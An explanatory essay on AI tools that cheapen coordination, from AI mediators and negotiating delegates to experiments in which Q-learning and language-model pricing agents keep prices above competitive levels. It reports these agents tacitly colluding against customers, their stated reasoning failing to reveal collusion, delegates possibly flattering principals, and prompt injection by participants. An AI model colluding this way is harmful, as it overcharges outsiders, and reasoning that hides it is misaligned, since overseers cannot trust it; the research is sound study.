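# AI-enabled coordination: collusion, cartels and coups versus the benefits of cooperation

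## What does it take to coordinate, and which parts can AI make cheaper?

Coordination means that several parties adjust their actions to fit one another's, for good ends or bad. Drivers who keep to the same side of the road coordinate, and so do allied armies, trade unions and smuggling rings. Most coordination takes work because the parties have to find one another, agree on something, and have some reason to believe the others will keep their word. Researchers and companies are now building AI systems that take over parts of this work. These systems are coordination technologies, meaning tools that make it easier to find partners, bargain, verify or enforce agreements, or settle disputes.

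An AI mediator takes information from each side privately and then proposes an agreement. Suppose the commanders of two armies each tell it which towns they would give up and how long their supplies will last. They wouldn't tell each other, since admitting weakness invites harder demands, but the mediator can compare the two accounts and propose a ceasefire line that both would accept. Suppose two cement manufacturers each tell the same mediator their costs, their spare capacity and the price at which they would stop undercutting each other. It can then propose a price for both to charge. The software does almost the same work in both cases, but civilians benefit from the ceasefire, while cement buyers pay more.

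Cooperation is coordination that leaves each participant better off than it would be acting alone. Collusion is cooperation, usually secret, that benefits its members at the expense of outsiders, the people who are affected by an agreement but not party to it. The commanders and the cement makers both cooperate, but only the cement makers collude. A mediator that hears only from the negotiating parties learns little about outsiders, so it may be unable to tell whether the deal it is brokering is collusive.

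People disagree about whether easier coordination will do more good than harm. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, guesses that such tools will prevent bad outcomes more often than they enable them, because few people are truly malicious, though it concedes that they could help someone grab power. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, also want the tools built sooner, but warn that some could let small cliques gain power and hold it at everyone else's expense.

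### The five tasks

A deal involves up to five tasks and can fail at any of them. The parties must find one another, agree on terms, verify that the others comply, and have some way to enforce the deal or settle disputes about it. Often they must also keep the arrangement, or the information behind it, private. The hardest task varies from deal to deal. Two cement makers can easily find each other and might fix a price within an hour, but each will keep suspecting the other of secret discounts, so verification is their hardest task. For a tenants' association in a large city, finding the members may be most of the work.

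Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a catalogue of tools that covers all five tasks. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six, ordered roughly by how feasible Forethought thinks they are with current systems: fast facilitation, automated negotiation, cheap arbitration, background networking, structured transparency for democratic oversight, and confidential monitoring. These are design sketches, and the feasibility judgements are informed opinion, not test results. As of late 2026, some of the ideas have real counterparts. Facilitation services exist, an arbitration body sells an AI-drafted award, and the AI company Anthropic has run a small market in which AI systems did all the haggling.

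### Finding partners

Background networking is Forethought's tool for people who would gain from meeting but do not know it. A user shares social media posts, search history, email or chatbot logs, or types in some wishes. A language model condenses this into a private profile of what the person wants and can offer, and may ask the user about the points it is least certain of. The profiles go into a registry. Software acting for each user searches it and finds just enough about a possible match to show whether it merits a closer look. The user then receives a notification or, in a more ambitious version, an introduction that is already under way.

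Forethought believes that current systems are good enough to start building such a registry. It expects people to pay for the service, much as they pay brokers, although a registry with few users has little to offer and would have to begin in some niche. Privacy is the serious obstacle. Companies and states can use widely visible profiles for surveillance, harassment or exploitation, but if nobody can see the profiles, criminals can look for accomplices undisturbed. Forethought suggests a filter to control who sees which data, but says it does not know how best to handle the problem.

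### Agreeing on terms

Two of the six technologies cheapen the search for terms, one for groups and the other for parties with opposed interests.

Fast facilitation helps a group of roughly 3 to 300 people make a decision. The system starts with written background and a short private conversation with each participant. It uses these to map the considerations and the points of agreement and disagreement, researches missing facts, and identifies the people whose views are most likely to change the map. Then it drafts a consensus statement or a next step, and revises it in response to participants' feedback until it has as much support as it can get. Forethought rates this "fairly feasible", pointing to the Habermas Machine, a 2024 research system that drafted group statements from individual opinions, and to existing facilitation services such as Chord. It is less sure that current models can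 map any discussion while it is still going on. Participants may also cheat by lying or by prompt injection, which means planting text that overrides the model's instructions.

In automated negotiation, an AI delegate negotiates or acts for one person or organisation, its principal. The delegate reads the relevant documents, asks the principal what matters most, chooses a bargaining strategy and asks further questions when something important turns up. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator, which searches for a deal that all sides would welcome. The mediator may hear confidential information from each side but must not pass it across. Each principal then gets a proposal and an analysis of what it would take to win more. Much of the saving comes from the amount of negotiation AI can do. 80,000 Hours, for example, imagines a system that simulates thousands of hours of negotiation before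 it proposes anything.

More computing power does not remove every obstacle, however. Forethought concedes that, because of certain impossibility theorems, a party will sometimes do best by misleading the mediator. The best known of these, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, concerns a seller and a buyer who each know privately what an item is worth to them. If either can walk away, either can lie about their valuation, and nobody subsidises the sale, then no procedure can secure every trade that would benefit both. For example, if each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. On average, the pair lose about 16% of the gains they could have had. A more capable mediator cannot avoid this loss if it has to rely on what the parties choose to tell it.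 Forethought's more modest aim is a design in which lying seldom benefits the liar, or in which the parties cannot easily work out when it would.

Forethought says people can already experiment with AI delegates that negotiate for them, preferably on low-stakes matters such as the office thermostat. It adds that high-stakes bargaining would need security that does not exist, and that nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably serve its principal's deeper interests rather than flatter the principal.

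In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI delegates traded real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Each employee received a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling the AI model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. The delegates then traded on the office messaging system for a week in December 2025, and no human approved any deal. In the market whose results counted, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants who later rated the deals for fairness put them near the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The short interviews did not always give the delegates enough information. For example, one man's delegate bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

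Anthropic ran three further markets in parallel, and in two of the four it randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. People with the weaker delegate did not notice the disadvantage, and rated their deals as fair as the others did (4.06 against 4.05). Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. Telling a delegate to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

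The participants were volunteers trading household clutter with colleagues, and few had any reason to deceive anyone. The delegates also dealt directly with one another, so the trial did not test the confidential mediator. It does support one of Forethought's worries, that the wealthy will have better tools because good ones take a lot of computation to run.

Forethought expects people to use AI delegates well beyond negotiation, for instance in networking and group facilitation. It also allows for one person using several delegates, a coalition sharing one, or a delegate existing only for a single bargain.

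### Checking that the others comply

Many agreements never happen because neither side could check whether the other was complying, or could check only by seeing information the other won't share. Confidential monitoring means checking that a party keeps a deal without revealing its private data to the others. In Forethought's design, organisations A and B jointly hire an AI auditor and write down the questions it must answer. The auditor goes through all of A's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. Both organisations receive a report giving the auditor's conclusions and its assessment of how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The auditor's servers then delete A's data. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest a similar role for AI arms inspectors, which a state might admit if it could trust them not to leak.

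Forethought places this technology last of the six because the valuable uses need very high reliability. B must trust that A did not give the auditor forged records, and A must trust that the auditor will not keep or leak anything. Ambitious versions would prove, from the hardware up, exactly which program is running. Forethought suggests several early uses, which it calls low-confidence guesses: checking that a litigant withheld only privileged documents, showing investors that a firm is viable without disclosing its accounts, or confirming that goods come from ethical sources without naming the suppliers. It suggests starting with prototypes, including a system that tries to detect whether its environment is real or counterfeit.

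Structured transparency for democratic oversight applies similar tools to public institutions to benefit citizens, who are not party to any contract. An oversight body collects an institution's operational records along with its press releases, budgets and regulatory filings. AI systems compare the public claims with the internal records and flag mismatches by type and severity, and human reviewers look at the serious ones. Forethought suggests such a check might have caught the problems with the British Post Office's Horizon computer system, which led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. In the more ambitious version, the AI works continuously inside a sealed data store that no human can read in full.

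Forethought thinks the basic comparison can be done fairly reliably today. Keeping false alarms rare across huge volumes of records is harder, and if an institution doctors its own files, the task becomes as demanding as confidential monitoring. Political obstacles may matter more than technical ones, since continuous access to government data would probably require new laws, which the institutions concerned may resist. There is no obvious customer who would pay for the wider benefits of either kind of monitoring, so Forethought suggests that governments and philanthropists provide some of the funding.

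### Enforcing the deal and settling disputes

A $5,000 contract is hardly worth signing if a dispute over it would cost $10,000 to resolve. Cheap arbitration would make such contracts worthwhile. In Forethought's sketch, software reads the contract and the parties confirm that it has understood the terms. If a dispute arises, the system gathers documents, transaction logs and messages, interviews both sides, simulates a debate between reasonable points of view, and issues a ruling with its reasons. The ruling can take effect automatically if the parties have put money in escrow. The loser can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for human auditors, and can go to court as a last resort.

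Forethought thinks language models can already do basic versions of most of this. But their judgement may still be too weak when the stakes are high, and they cannot resolve conflicting digital evidence about physical events. Nobody can yet verify a system's neutrality to the standard the full design requires, and courts would also have to recognise the rulings.

The closest existing product is narrower. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division, AAA-ICDR (2025), launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), both parties file their documents, the system summarises the case, and the parties correct the summary. A human arbitrator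 reviews the summary and the parties' comments, the system drafts a legal analysis and an award, and the human revises the draft and issues the final version. Both sides must opt in. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 past awards.

According to the association's own early testing, the procedure costs 35% to 45% less than an ordinary documents-only arbitration and takes 20% to 25% less time. It is unclear how much of the deciding the human still does, because the association had published no firm guidance on the depth of the human's review when Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* appeared. And since a human issues every award, we cannot tell from this product whether parties or courts would accept a ruling from software alone. The law firm Dechert reported in May, in *Arbitration* (2026), that the association planned to extend the tool to other kinds of dispute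 later in the year. Dechert considered the tool unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complex facts.

In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a companion product for use earlier in a dispute, the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding forecast of how an arbitrator might decide. A company that learns it would probably lose has a reason to settle, so this software can lower the cost of reaching agreement as well as the cost of disputes.

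### Keeping the arrangement private

Several of the six technologies depend on secrecy, though none has it as its sole purpose. The mediator keeps confidences, the networking registry hides most of each profile, and the auditor deletes what it has read. Forethought's overview of the series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (February 2026), puts arbitration, monitoring and structured transparency under a separate heading, "assurance and privacy".

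Parties to a deal may want to keep information from each other, or to keep the deal itself secret from outsiders. The rival commanders want to hide their supply figures from each other, though they may be glad to announce the ceasefire. The cement makers need to hide their agreement because price-fixing brings in the authorities if it is discovered. A tool built to keep information private may also help keep deals secret, and Forethought singles out confidential coordination tools as the ones that could serve price-fixers, crime rings and coup plotters.

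### Analysing the rules

Much coordination consists of setting rules for later coordination, such as a company charter, a treaty or a voting procedure. Forethought calls tools that help people foresee how such rules will play out "charter tech". The system turns rules written in ordinary language into a model of who holds which role, who may do what, and how many votes each decision takes. It then looks for familiar weaknesses, such as a chair who controls the agenda, and may run simulations in which some participants are malicious. The user gets a forecast of how the rules are likely to work in practice, a list of ways to abuse them, and safer wording that keeps the drafters' intent.

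Charter tech would make it easier to agree on terms and could prevent some disputes. Forethought doesn't reach a firm conclusion about how well current models would do the analysis. It proposes testing the analyses on open-source software projects and online organisations that change their rules often, where forecasts can soon be checked against results. An analysis that shows a board which clause would let a faction take control is just as useful to the faction, so Forethought wants charter tech to be transparent and as widely available as possible.

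## When does cooperation inside a group harm people outside it?

Once there are three people, two of them can freely agree to a bargain that harms the third. Vitalik Buterin discusses this problem in "Coordination, Good and Bad" (2020), an essay in his collection *Proof of Stake*. He helped create Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together.

He has no doubt that a world in which everyone coordinated with everyone would be far better than one in which people all acted alone, but he denies that every increase in coordination is an improvement. He pictures a landscape with isolation in one corner and complete coordination in the opposite one. Between them are some safe, productive places and some deep holes, where a few people coordinate against the rest.

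His examples vary widely. A lobbyist who bribes a politician cooperates with the politician, and a voter who sells a vote cooperates with the buyer. Sellers who raise their prices together harm their customers. The largest operators of a blockchain's computers can together take control of the ledger and harm its other users. People who gave their lives for Germany or Japan in the Second World War were also cooperating, and the people those countries attacked suffered for it. This last example is the most uncomfortable because most of those who took part were neither greedy nor secretive.

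Coordination among only some of the people affected can be worse than none, because it can remove rivalry that protected the others. When two cement makers compete, each risks losing customers to the other if it raises its price. An agreement between the makers to raise prices together removes that risk, while their customers remain unorganised. The customers lose more than the makers gain, because some stop buying cement and neither side gets the value of those lost sales. If the customers could bargain as a group, they could afford to pay the makers not to raise the price. Coordination that included the customers could therefore avoid the harm caused by coordination among the makers alone.

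### A prize that any two of three can take

In game theory, the majority game is a small model of how coalitions form and break up. Ana, Ben and Cleo have $300 to divide, and any two can outvote the third and take all of it. Suppose they start with $100 each. Ana and Ben can do better by taking $150 each and leaving Cleo with nothing. Cleo then offers Ben $200 to change sides and keeps $100 for herself, so both gain. Ana, now left with nothing, can offer Cleo $150 to abandon Ben.

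No division of the $300 ends the cycle. A division is stable only if every pair gets at least $300 between them, because otherwise that pair could get more by breaking away. If the three shares are x, y and z, then x + y, y + z and x + z must each be at least $300. Adding the three conditions gives 2(x + y + z) ≥ $900, so the shares must total at least $450, but the players have only $300. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no coalition can overturn the core, and in this game it is empty.

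The prize stays at $300 throughout, so the model leaves out any wealth that coordination destroys. In real politics or business, some wealth would probably be wasted too, since people spend time and money courting allies. The excluded player's one protection in the model is the chance to make a better offer. A commitment device, meaning anything that penalises or prevents backing out of a promise or threat, can take that protection away. If Ana and Ben can bind themselves to $150 each before Cleo speaks to either, she permanently gets nothing. Easier bargaining would therefore make the alliances change faster, but the first pair to sign would have the advantage if commitments became easier to make. Requiring all three to consent would also stop the cycle, though each could then hold out for a larger share.

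Buterin argues that anyone who wants a stable institution has to make collusion harder to start and maintain, especially on a large scale. That requires some way to tell collusion apart from ordinary behaviour.

### A price that could be honest or fixed

Often nobody can recognise collusion from the colluders' behaviour. Buterin imagines three sellers of the same product. Acting independently, each might charge from $5 to $10, depending on its costs, its supply problems and how little its owner is willing to work for. If they collude, they might charge from $8 to $13. An observer who sees one of them charging $8.75 can't tell whether it has high costs or has low costs and an agreement with its competitors.

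A law against charging more than $8 would catch the cartel, but it would also punish honest sellers in a year when costs were high. A law against agreeing on prices avoids this problem, if somebody can enforce it. Sellers with high costs may still charge $8.75, and sellers with low costs have to compete. The ranges of honest and cartel prices overlap only partly, so a price of $12 would look suspicious. But to know where the honest range ends, an observer would need to know the sellers' costs, which they keep private.

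Voting raises the same difficulty, because a ballot cast for a party the voter likes looks identical to one the voter was paid to cast. The designer of a voting system cannot know in advance which party deserves to win, only that elections work tolerably when people vote according to their own views and very badly when they can sell their votes.

Markets for votes work badly because votes are cheap to buy. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a policy that would cost each of them $100. If each of the other 1,000 is equally likely to vote either way, a single voter has about a 2.5% chance of breaking a tie. Her vote is worth about $2.50 to her, so a briber can buy it for $3. A majority of 501 votes costs the briber $1,503, while the policy costs the voters $100,100 in total. A secret ballot undermines this trade because the voter can't prove how she voted.

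### Coercion and competition

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a field of research on AI that helps people and machines cooperate. Their paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, also discussed what could go wrong if the field succeeded, including collusion.

Cooperation inside a group can harm the people it leaves out. Cryptocurrencies, hidden online markets and the reputation systems on those markets help criminals work together, and greater unity inside one country can endanger its rivals. Groups also cooperate to transfer wealth to themselves without producing anything, which economists call rent-seeking. Cooperation can also do harm by reducing useful competition. Competition makes people work harder, reveals information they would prefer to keep private, and moves resources to where they do the most good. Schools forbid students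 to share answers in an exam for this kind of reason, and journals forbid reviewers to ask authors for payment, even when both parties would welcome the deal.

Research on cooperation may also make coercion more effective. A negotiator who understands what the other side fears can use that knowledge to find a compromise or make a threat. An AI system that learns to send believable messages and notice when others are lying has learned much of what a good liar needs. The ability to commit to an action makes a blackmailer's threats credible, just as it does promises. Buterin counts blackmail as collusion, as when someone threatens to reveal an affair unless the victim votes a certain way. Treating the two separately seems clearer, since members of a cartel gain from their arrangement and a blackmail victim doesn't.

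Dafoe and colleagues doubt that anyone can build tools that help only with cooperation, because much cooperation depends on coercion. A contract works because each party accepts punishment if it breaks its word, and many people think a functioning state needs a monopoly on violence. Groups have also often learned to cooperate because they were competing with other groups, and contests between teams may be a good way to train AI systems in teamwork. But systems trained this way may well also learn to bully and outmanoeuvre rivals.

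They nevertheless hypothesize that large, widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate will usually do more good than harm. They reason that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is only a possible side effect. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the harm can exceed the benefit, as it does when customers lose more than a cartel gains. They acknowledge that the argument's strength depends on the social setting.

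They also argue that coercive skills tend to cancel out. If two chess players both take lessons, neither gains much advantage over the other, but if two people both become better at cooperating, each benefits from the other's improvement. They extend the point to destructive power, observing that leaders with nuclear weapons have behaved more cautiously towards one another. But this works only between parties who can both retaliate. A chess player who hasn't had lessons loses more often to one who has, and deterrence that works for decades may still fail once and cause enormous harm.

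They also appeal to history, in which larger cooperative structures have tended to prevail over smaller, more parasitic ones, from single cells to organisms and from tribes to states. This is some evidence that cooperation is powerful, but less clearly evidence that outsiders did well, since many large states grew by conquering their neighbours.

### Why small groups organise more easily

The hypothesis covers only improvements that are widely shared. Yet even if everyone had the same tools, some groups would find them much easier to use than others. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that, contrary to a common assumption, self-interested people in a large group will not act on a shared interest unless someone compels them or offers them a separate reward. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that this became known as the "zero contribution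 thesis".

The argument concerns collective goods, such as cleaner air, which nobody can provide to some members of a group and withhold from others. A resident who campaigns against pollution spends her own time and money but gets only a small part of the benefit, and if she stays at home she breathes the same air as the campaigners. Olson quotes the philosopher David Hume, who compares two neighbours with a thousand. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people can hardly agree on a plan, and each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

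Olson argues that collective action gets harder as a group grows. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, and it becomes less likely that a few members would gain enough to pay for the collective good themselves. Communicating, bargaining and running an organisation also cost more. In a group of two or three firms, each one notices what the others do, and a single firm may gain enough from a higher price to bear much of the burden of raising it alone. Small groups may therefore succeed without outside pressure, though they usually provide less of the good than would be best for them.

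AI tools could collect pledges from a thousand people in an afternoon, but pledges may not solve the problem. A friendly critic proposed to Olson that the group provide the good only if nearly all members promise to contribute, and Olson thought this would fail. If the plan can survive a few refusals, each person has a reason to refuse. If it needs every pledge, any member can demand a bribe for signing, and since all of them can do this, the group will probably end up with nothing.

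A serious objection to this argument is that large groups often do organise. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) cites research on American riots and campus protests of the 1960s in which group size was the best predictor of unrest. The paper accepts Olson's logic for goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of people who share them. If a department of 10 needs 5 computer terminals and a department of 100 needs 50, a professor who buys one terminal improves her own access by a tenth in the small department and by a hundredth in the large one. But many collective goods, such as a bridge or a campaign for a new law, cost the same however many people benefit.

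Large groups have the advantage with goods of that kind because they are more likely to include someone who cares enough to pay and can afford to. If 1 person in 100 would pay the whole cost, the probability that a group of n people includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for a group of 10, just over 60% for a group of 100, and practically certain for a group of 1,000. Oliver and Marwell add that a larger group may need fewer contributors. If a software package costs $125 and everyone will give exactly $5, 25 people must contribute. If people's limits vary around $5, a group of 100 can raise the money from its 20 most generous members, and a group of 10,000 can raise it from 16.

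They conclude that the obstacle is the high cost of the good, not the number of people who share it. That makes easier coordination look more promising for large groups than it does in Olson's account. But it won't be enough for every large group, because their calculation depends on a few people having unusually strong interests or a lot of money, and their software example leaves out the work of bringing the contributors together.

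### When coordination gets cheaper for everyone

A group forms when its total gain is greater than the cost of coordinating. Society benefits only when that gain, minus the loss to outsiders, is greater than the cost. Suppose a cartel would gain 9 and its customers would lose 12. If coordinating costs 10, the cartel isn't worth forming. If AI tools reduce the cost to 2, the cartel forms, its members are 7 better off, and society is 5 worse off (9 − 12 − 2).

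A thousand residents would each gain 0.05 from acting together, or 50 in all, and would harm nobody. They do nothing when organising costs each of them 0.1, but if the cost drops to 0.01 they organise, and society gains 40. The same technology also creates a cartel, which reduces the overall gain to 35.

These numbers favour the residents, whose costs fall by 90% while the cartel's fall by 80%. An equal percentage fall for both groups gives a less comfortable picture:

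| Fall in both groups' costs | Cartel forms? | Residents organise? | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | No | 0 |
| 20% | Yes | No | −11 |
| 40% | Yes | No | −9 |
| 60% | Yes | Yes | +3 |
| 80% | Yes | Yes | +25 |
| 90% | Yes | Yes | +36 |

The cartel was nearly worth forming at the old cost, so it forms once costs fall by just over 10%. The residents need a fall of more than half to form their association. Between those two points, society gets the cartel without the association, and it does not recover the loss until costs have fallen by about 57%. Other numbers would move these points or reverse the order, but the example shows that an equal fall in costs for everyone can make things worse before it makes them better. If small groups are generally closer to the point of organising, as Olson's argument suggests, the early effects of cheaper coordination could be worse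 than the later ones.

The example also treats the thousand residents as one person deciding whether 50 is more than 10. If each resident supplies a thousandth of the effort and this produces a thousandth of the benefit, her contribution is worth 0.05 to the group and 0.00005 to her. It costs her 0.01, which is 200 times what she gains, so a self-interested resident will not contribute even after the tools arrive. The association needs something more, such as a service that only paying members receive, or an unusual member of the kind that Oliver and Marwell describe. If one landlord stands to gain 12 of the 50, and the total cost is a fixed sum that anyone can pay, she will pay 10 to organise the neighbourhood, though she would not have paid 100.

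The example also assumes, generously, that every group has equal access to good AI tools. If only the cartel can afford them, society loses 5 and gains nothing. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker AI delegate got worse prices and did not notice, so a group with poor tools may not know to ask for better ones.

The need for secrecy may work against the cartel, though. Unlike the residents, who can put up posters, the cartel has to hide, and its members must worry that one of them will talk. Buterin points out that five companies find it much harder to join in something widely considered wrong than in something harmless, even with the same means of communication. The operators of Ethereum's computers could readily agree to raise the limit on computation in each new block of the ledger, but that didn't mean they could agree as easily to attack the ledger. If the risk of exposure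 adds an expected penalty of 8 to the cartel's costs, the total is 10 even with the new tools, and the cartel doesn't form. A tool that also made the agreement harder to detect would shrink the penalty and let the cartel form. It would also hurt the customers in a second way, since people who don't know they are being overcharged have no reason to organise against it.

Finally, the example assumes that the residents harm nobody. A thousand neighbours might instead use the same tools to keep a drug treatment clinic out of their district. If the patients lost more than 40 as a result, the association, like the cartel, would make society worse off.

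## Do AI pricing agents keep prices high without being told to?

Cement makers that fix a price have to hide their agreement, but firms can sometimes keep prices high without any agreement. If each firm expects its rivals to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, it may decide not to cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is hard to address under competition law, which mostly targets agreements.

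Since 2020, researchers have run many experiments in which AI systems set prices for competing firms with no instruction except to make money. The systems often end up charging supracompetitive prices, which are higher than independent competition would produce. The size of the gap depends heavily on the system, its instructions and the information it has.

### When undercutting doesn't pay

Suppose n firms make identical cement at the same cost, and every customer buys from the cheapest. If all of them charge the monopoly price, which maximises their combined profit π, each earns π/n per period. A firm that charges one cent less takes the whole market and earns almost π. The others see this at the end of the period and drop their prices to cost for good, so no firm makes a profit again.

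To compare the two choices we need the discount factor δ, which is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth today. Keeping the price high is worth (π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals π/(n(1 − δ)). Undercutting is worth π, once. The firm therefore leaves its price alone if π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. The profit from cheating stays the same as the number of firms grows, but each firm has a smaller share to lose.

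Now suppose the others take k periods to respond. The cheat earns π in each of those periods, which is worth π(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For five firms, a four-period lag in responding raises the required discount factor from 0.80 to about 0.946. If the firms' discount factor is 0.9, they can sustain the high price when they respond within two periods (0.9² = 0.81), but not when they take three (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

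Software that checks rivals' prices every hour can make collusion possible in a market where it used to fail, because a seller who undercuts the others no longer has time to profit before they respond. Public price lists help customers compare sellers, but they also help sellers watch one another. On Amazon, a seller's software can retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. Fast monitoring helps colluding sellers much less in a market like cement, where secret discounts don't appear on any list.

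The condition shouldn't be read as a forecast, however. If firms discount the future only because of a 10% annual interest rate, five of them could tolerate a lag of more than two years, and with daily monitoring the condition would hold for over 3,000 firms. Real firms are less patient than this, since products become obsolete and managers change jobs. More importantly, the condition shows that high prices can last once everyone expects retaliation, but not that firms will come to expect it. Charging the competitive price forever is also stable at the same discount factor. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about repeated-game theory generally, noting that it shows which outcomes could persist but not which one a particular learning process will reach. To find that out, researchers have to run the programs against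 each other.

### Learning by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known early experiment. It used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimates of what each price is worth in each situation. The program tries a price, records the profit and adjusts that entry in the table. Over time it chooses the price with the highest estimate more often and a random one less often. In the main experiment, two such programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices they had both charged in the previous period, so each program had 225 situations and 3,375 entries to learn.

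The products are similar but not identical, so a price cut attracts only some of the rival's customers. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive benchmark, about 1.47, is the price at which neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is about 1.92. Because cheating brings in fewer customers than it would with identical products, two firms need a discount factor of only about 0.4 to sustain the monopoly price, and the programs had 0.95.

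Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive outcome and 100% is full monopoly. Across a wide range of learning settings, the two programs averaged between 70% and 90%. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, the figure was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. People seem to find tacit collusion harder. In early laboratory experiments, it was common between two sellers and almost never occurred among four, although some later experiments found more of it.

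High prices don't prove collusion, since a program may not have learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until prices had settled and forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When the settled price was 1.78, for example, the other program cut its price by about 13%. On average, the forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4%, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory, which cannot retaliate, priced close to the competitive level, as did programs that put little weight on the future. This is good evidence that retaliation was keeping prices high.

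It is less clear that Q-learning is a concern in practice. At the midpoint of the settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down. With one price change a day, that would take more than 2,300 years, though prices began to rise well before the end. Researchers also disagree about what causes the high prices in such experiments. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, reviews work showing that programs that explore too little can get stuck at high prices, and that prices may be competitive if a program also learns from what its other options would have earned.

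### Language models with a pricing job

Large language models don't need the long training period because their general training already covers a good deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a separate GPT-4 agent set prices for each firm in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, each agent received its unit cost, a price ceiling, both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous period. The researchers didn't tell the agents the demand formula or that the competitor was also an AI, and the agents could not exchange messages.

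Fish and colleagues tested two prompts, a profit prompt and an undercutting prompt, and both made long-run profit the "TOP PRIORITY". In the profit prompt, they told the agent to explore different strategies but avoid anything that undermined profitability. In the undercutting prompt, they invited risky or aggressive exploration and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. They ran each prompt 21 times for 300 periods and averaged the results over the last 50.

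Both prompts produced prices above the competitive price of 1.47. The undercutting prompt led to an average of 1.69, about halfway to the monopoly price. The profit prompt led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits near the monopoly maximum. The remark about undercutting gave the agents no new information. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether a lower price would typically sell more, agents with each prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20.

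In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, and the firms captured about 43% of the extra profit a full monopoly would have brought. They also ran auctions in which two agents bid repeatedly for an item they valued equally. Each bidder kept on average 11.5% of the item's value as profit when the prompt mentioned that lower winning bids mean higher profits, and 0.6% when it mentioned that higher bids win more often.

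The effect of prompt wording has replicated more clearly on a different model than the high prices have. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) reran the pricing experiment with the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again produced higher prices than the undercutting prompt. Prices under the profit prompt exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs, but exceeded the monopoly price in only about 5%. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level.

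#### Why didn't the agents undercut?

Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents were trying to avoid price wars. They searched 88,419 sentences from the agents' written plans and found 239 that mentioned a price war, of which 221 leaned towards avoiding one. These sentences were a tiny share of the text, and a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choices. So the researchers rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence warning against a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both tests erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Concern about price wars seems to raise prices, though by a small amount compared with the 0.45 gap between competitive and monopoly prices.

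The evidence for retaliation is weaker than it was for Q-learning. With the profit prompt, when one firm's price was 10 cents lower, the other firm's price averaged about 1 cent lower in the next period, and part of this response carried over into later periods. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

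But the punishment would be mild. Suppose both firms charge 1.90 and one drops to 1.70 for a single period. Under the market's demand formula, its profit in that period rises by about 19%. A rival that responded only at the average rate would later erase roughly a third of that gain, so the cut would still be profitable. Agents may respond more sharply to large cuts than the average suggests, and forcing a price cut, as in the Q-learning experiment, could show whether they do. If they don't, some of these high prices come from agents that passed up a profitable price cut, perhaps because they had absorbed the general business lesson that price wars are bad.

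*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the stated reasoning of nine language models with their pricing and found that reading the agents' reasoning did not reliably identify collusion.

### Firms that are not alike

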